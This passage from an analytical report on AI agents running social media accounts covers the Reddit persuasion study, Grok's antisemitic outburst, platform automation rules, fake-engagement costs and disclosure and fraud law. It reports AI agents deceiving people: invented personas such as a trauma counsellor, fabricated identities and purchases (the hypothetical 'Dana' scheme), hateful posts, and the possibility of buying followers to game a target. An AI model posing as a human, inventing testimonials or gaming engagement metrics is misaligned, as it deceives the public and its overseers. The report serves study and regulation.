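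Some of the accounts claimed identities that made their arguments more persuasive. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers said a person had reviewed every comment before it was posted. As with Larry's slideshows, this approval step did not stop the falsehoods.

The team tried three approaches. In the first, the model saw only the post. In the second, it also got guesses about the author's age, gender, location and politics, based on their posting history. The third used a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas. According to the team's draft, the first two changed people's minds in about 17% and 18% of the threads analysed, compared with 9% for the third and roughly 3% for human commenters.

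The third approach, which most resembles El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning, did worst. Imitating past winners may have made the model argue more like the forum's human members, who persuade less often. The comparison with people is rough, because human commenters choose which threads to answer and many put in little effort. The draft also doesn't show how much the invented identities contributed, because it doesn't compare the same arguments with and without them.

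The forum's moderators learned of the study only afterwards and made it public in April 2025. They objected that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments and that its members had not consented to psychological manipulation. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment and that people need to know how persuasive AI can be. They had also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

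The university's ethics commission issued a warning to the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks small. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The team then decided not to publish, so its figures have not had the scrutiny a full paper would get.

The two most successful approaches needed only a prompt and a capable model, with no training on an audience's reactions, so almost anyone who runs an agent could use this kind of persuasion. The agents could raise their scores by lying about who they were, but the researchers approved the lies.

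### Grok's instruction to be engaging

On July 8, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks in replies to users. xAI apologised four days later. It said the underlying model was not at fault and that an update to the code around it had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours.

After testing the instructions, xAI blamed three of them. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI said these led Grok to put engagement above its values and to reinforce hateful views already in a thread.

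Part of this is believable. Grok may have picked up the style of its feed, as Truth Terminal did, and an instruction to match the tone of a hateful thread would make that worse. But xAI published no figures from its tests, so outsiders can't tell how much the word "engaging" contributed compared with the other two instructions.

There are also reasons to think the explanation is incomplete. Days before the incident, xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed the line on July 8. Elon Musk had been complaining that Grok relied too much on mainstream sources and had just announced that it was much improved. The historian Angus Johnston pointed out that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok introduced the antisemitism, with no bigoted posts earlier in the thread. Musk's explanation,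 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", doesn't fit that example either.

Grok had no follower target, and according to xAI, nobody had trained it to win likes that week. If that is right, a few lines of prompt were enough to change how a widely used bot spoke to the public. People who run agents often write similar lines, such as a request for bold opinions or a human tone. They can easily test these lines before the account goes live by running the agent on the same hostile threads with and without them. A bad prompt is easier to fix than a badly trained model, and xAI removed the old instructions within a day.

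## Platform rules and laws on automated accounts

X allows automated accounts, and an agent that publishes its own posts under a bot label can stay within the rules. But X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, prohibit most of the tactics that win agents followers, including automatic likes, automatic posts about trending topics, bulk following, and replies to strangers whose posts contain a keyword. The account holder is responsible for anything an agent does with the account.

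### X's limits on labels and replies

X's *Developer Guidelines* require a bot to carry an "Automated" label, name its operator in its profile and link to an account that a person manages. Bots may not pretend to be human. X's *Authenticity* (2025) also bans fake personas meant to deceive, including those with AI-generated profile photos.

On X, the operator usually has to turn on the automated label, so readers can infer very little from a missing label. The exception is a type of bot account that has no password and that only software can use. X itself labels these accounts "Automated by @owner".

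X requires advance written approval for any AI bot that writes replies. Until 2026 it mostly had to catch violators afterwards, but it has since blocked much of this activity in its API, the interface through which outside software uses the site. In January it cut off apps that paid people to post, most of them crypto projects. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed these apps for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam", according to ForkLog.

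Since February 23, software on X's "self-serve" API plans can reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts, according to *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of X's developer changelog. In April X also removed follows, likes and quote-posts from these plans. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, says the plans are for hobbyists, prototypes and apps with few users. Enterprise customers are exempt from the February limit but still need approval for AI replies.

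Individuals who run growth agents are therefore the most affected. X Autopilot's replies to strangers, likes and follows would now fail on a self-serve plan. aixbt mostly answers people who mention it, which the API still permits. At X's price of one cent per invited reply, aixbt's 2,000 answers a day would cost about $20.

These limits don't stop an agent that opens X in a browser and clicks "Reply", as the Village's agents do on other sites. X also bans this and threatens permanent suspension, but it can enforce the ban only when it detects the automation. In July 2026 it removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Search Engine Journal reports that Bier said most of the spammers in one wave were posting about AI to grow their accounts and attract paid promotion from AI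 companies.

X now also asks the owners of suspicious accounts for a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). This should make it harder to run hundreds of accounts. But an operator with one agent can pass by looking into the camera, because the check shows that a person is holding the phone, not who writes the posts.

### LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and YouTube

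LinkedIn is the strictest of the large platforms. Its user agreement allows profiles only for real people and bans bots that post, comment or like without permission. Kyle Law's profile, which stayed up for five months before LinkedIn removed it, would have broken the agreement even with an honest biography.

The other three put more emphasis on what a post looks like.

- Meta bans fake accounts and artificially boosted popularity in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*. It also requires users to label photorealistic video and realistic audio made with AI.
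- TikTok requires a label on realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, and bans fake engagement.
- YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic scenes and people. It bans automated views and subscribers, and it can refuse advertising income to channels of repetitive, mass-produced videos.

Larry's images of rooms probably need an AI label on TikTok because they look like photographs of real homes. The Village agents' animated explainers mostly don't need one on YouTube, even though no person made them, so viewers can't conclude that a person runs a channel because a video has no AI label.

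### What happens to bought engagement

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, regularly tests social media platforms by buying fake engagement and checking how much of it remains. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports on the latest round, from September to November 2025. The researchers registered 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts, and ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers.

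The sellers delivered about 99,000 likes, comments, shares and views, which the researchers traced to 30,011 fake accounts. The researchers counted how much of this engagement remained after four weeks and checked after five weeks whether the accounts still existed.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Bought engagement still in place |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
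| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The two TikTok figures come from the same publication, which gives one in a table and the other in the text. VKontakte, a Russian network, deleted nearly all the fake accounts but did not remove most of their likes and comments, and Bluesky removed none of the likes or comments.

The platforms removed an average of 50% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024, mainly through their own detection. When the researchers reported a sample of the surviving accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them, and X removed 2.5%.

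The engagement was very cheap. Ten euros would buy 156,000 views on X. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give €252 as the cost of this order and, elsewhere, as the cost of a separate test with paid advertisements, so one of the totals may be wrong. If €252 is the cost of this order, each item of engagement cost about a quarter of a cent.

Fake accounts cost 1.3 cents each on X and 0.8 cents on Instagram. If the platforms remove these accounts at the rates in the table, an operator who wants 10,000 fake followers to remain after five weeks would need about 55,600 accounts on X, for roughly €720, or 12,800 on Instagram, for about €100. Ready-made followers may cost more or less than this, and a sudden jump in followers might attract attention, but buying them would get moltybuilds90 to its target much sooner than replying to strangers.

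A follower count is therefore weak evidence that an agent is good at anything. It is even weaker if the agent has a wallet and a follower target, because buying followers is then one of the cheapest ways to reach the target. There is no evidence that any of the agents described earlier did this. Purchased likes also distort the feedback an agent learns from. If every post gets the same hundred purchased likes, the agent can't tell from its log which post people enjoyed.

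The test also provides little evidence about whether platforms can spot a single well-written agent, because the sellers' accounts work in bulk, which leaves patterns. Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, contributed a section on newer bots that join existing conversations with AI-written text and are harder to find. The researchers recommend looking at timing and at links between accounts. I expect the links to help more. Timing alone worked poorly for Li on Moltbook.

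### Disclosure laws in the EU and the United States

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It puts different duties on providers, who develop an AI system or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, who use one.

Providers of AI systems that talk to people must design them so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of generators already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add these marks, so the marking duty now applies to them too.

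Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For large companies, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the EU AI Act, an operator who rents a finished agent is normally a deployer, but one who builds an agent from a model and an open-source harness may well be its provider, and would then have to make sure readers are told they are talking to an AI. The Act can apply to operators outside the EU if people in the EU use the agent's output. It exempts individual deployers acting for purely personal reasons, but that exemption would be hard to claim for an account that sells something.

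The deepfake duty does not clearly cover invented influencers. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. Emily Hart did not resemble any particular person, though a regulator could argue that a realistic picture of a nurse still meets the definition.

California's bot law, in force since 2019, covers anyone who uses a bot to communicate with people in the state. They violate it only if they intend to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity, and do so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. They are not liable if they clearly disclose that the account is a bot.

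The law also covers only accounts where a person is responsible for almost none of the posts. X Autopilot could be covered, but Truth Terminal might not have been, because Ayrey chose which drafts to publish. Having a person approve posts can therefore exempt an account from the law, even if the account misleads people just as much.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has banned the trade in fake followers since October 2024. Its rule applies to sellers, and to buyers who knew or should have known that the followers were fake and who use them to exaggerate their influence for a commercial purpose. The rule covers operators of automated agents too, and an operator who gives an agent a budget and a follower target without ever checking what it buys would struggle to plead ignorance.

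The same rule bans businesses from creating reviews and testimonials by customers who don't exist. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. If viewers took Doublespeed's Chloe Davis for a customer, her recommendation of a massage roller is close to what the FTC meant to ban.

New York's law on synthetic performers, which took effect in June 2026, requires whoever produces an advertisement to disclose any computer-generated performer who looks human but isn't a recognisable real person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law would cover a video of Chloe Davis but not aixbt's cartoon frog. It applies only if the producer has actual knowledge, so an operator whose agent made the video unprompted might not be liable.

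### When the operator holds the token

No law treats an agent as a person who can be held responsible for its own posts. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for wrong advice from its website chatbot, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but an operator who profits from an agent's posts would have an even weaker case for blaming the agent.

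In the United States, the harder problem is which regulator has authority over the token. On February 27, 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stated that typical memecoins are not securities. To decide whether something is a security, US courts ask whether buyers put money into a common enterprise and expect profit from other people's efforts. The staff reasoned that memecoin buyers don't, because the price comes from speculation and popularity, as with a collectible.

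Buyers of such coins are therefore not protected by federal securities law. The statement has no legal force of its own, and it does not cover tokens called "memecoins" merely to avoid the rules.

GOAT fits the staff's description fairly well, but Luna's and aixbt's tokens fit it less well because some buyers were counting on a known team to improve the agent and add uses for the token. If a court found such a token to be a security, the SEC could bring fraud charges, and any promoter the issuer had paid, in money or tokens, would have to disclose the payment.

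Other fraud rules apply whether or not the token is a security:

- Federal prosecutors can charge wire fraud if someone lies online to get people's money.
- The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) can pursue fraud in commodity sales, and courts have accepted that some crypto tokens are commodities.
- State attorneys general can use their own consumer and fraud laws.

The EU's crypto regulation, MiCA, comes closest to describing this conduct. Its definition of market manipulation includes voicing an opinion in the media about a crypto-asset one holds, then profiting from the effect on its price, without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. The rule covers only assets that trade on a platform MiCA recognises, or for which someone has applied for such trading, so a new coin from pump.fun may fall outside it.

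### An undisclosed agent that praises its operator's token

In a hypothetical case, an American buys 20 million units of a token called MOSS for $100,000. He sets up an agent on X as "Dana", a nurse who trades on her lunch breaks, and tells it to grow the account and get people talking about MOSS. He never tells it to lie. The agent replies to strangers who mention crypto and writes, as Dana, that she put her bonus into MOSS. Three weeks later the price has doubled, and he sells half his tokens for $100,000. The account has followers in California, New York and Germany.

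| What happened | Rules it probably breaks | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| The agent poses as a nurse, with no bot label | X's rules on labels and fake personas; the AI Act, if he is the provider; perhaps California's bot law | X, a German regulator, California prosecutors |
| It replies to strangers | X's rules on unsolicited and AI-written replies | X |
| It claims to have bought MOSS with a bonus | The FTC's ban on fake testimonials | The FTC |
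| Nobody discloses the operator's holding | US rules on deceptive endorsements; MiCA, if the token is covered | The FTC, European market regulators |
| He sells after the posts raise the price | Wire fraud and commodities fraud, if he intended to deceive buyers | Federal prosecutors, the CFTC |

New York's law would matter if Dana also appeared in a promotional video. It is uncertain whether California's law applies, because it concerns goods and services and a court would have to decide whether a memecoin is either.

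The agent invented the bonus, and the operator may not have known about it at first. X can suspend the account regardless. The FTC can treat a claim as deceptive without proving that anyone meant to deceive, although it needs to show some knowledge to win civil penalties. Fraud charges require intent, so prosecutors would look for evidence that the operator read the post before he sold, and the harness's logs could contain it.

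If he instead labeled the account as a bot, stated in its profile that he owns MOSS, and had the agent post only opinions, with no invented purchases and no replies to strangers, almost none of the entries in the table would apply. He could still profit if the price rose, and people who bought late could still lose most of their money.

In practice, X could act first, because it can suspend Dana without identifying the operator or proving what he intended. It can't return anyone's money. Buyers could sue the operator for misrepresentation, but they would have to find him, and a suspension may remove the posts they need as evidence.

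The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Personas Drive Viral Crypto Scams on X* (2026) describes a similar scheme. ZachXBT, a private investigator who traces crypto transactions, exposed more than ten X accounts with AI-generated personas. The accounts spread sensational falsehoods about war to gain an audience, then steered it towards crypto scams, including pump-and-dump schemes. The operation had already made a six-figure profit.
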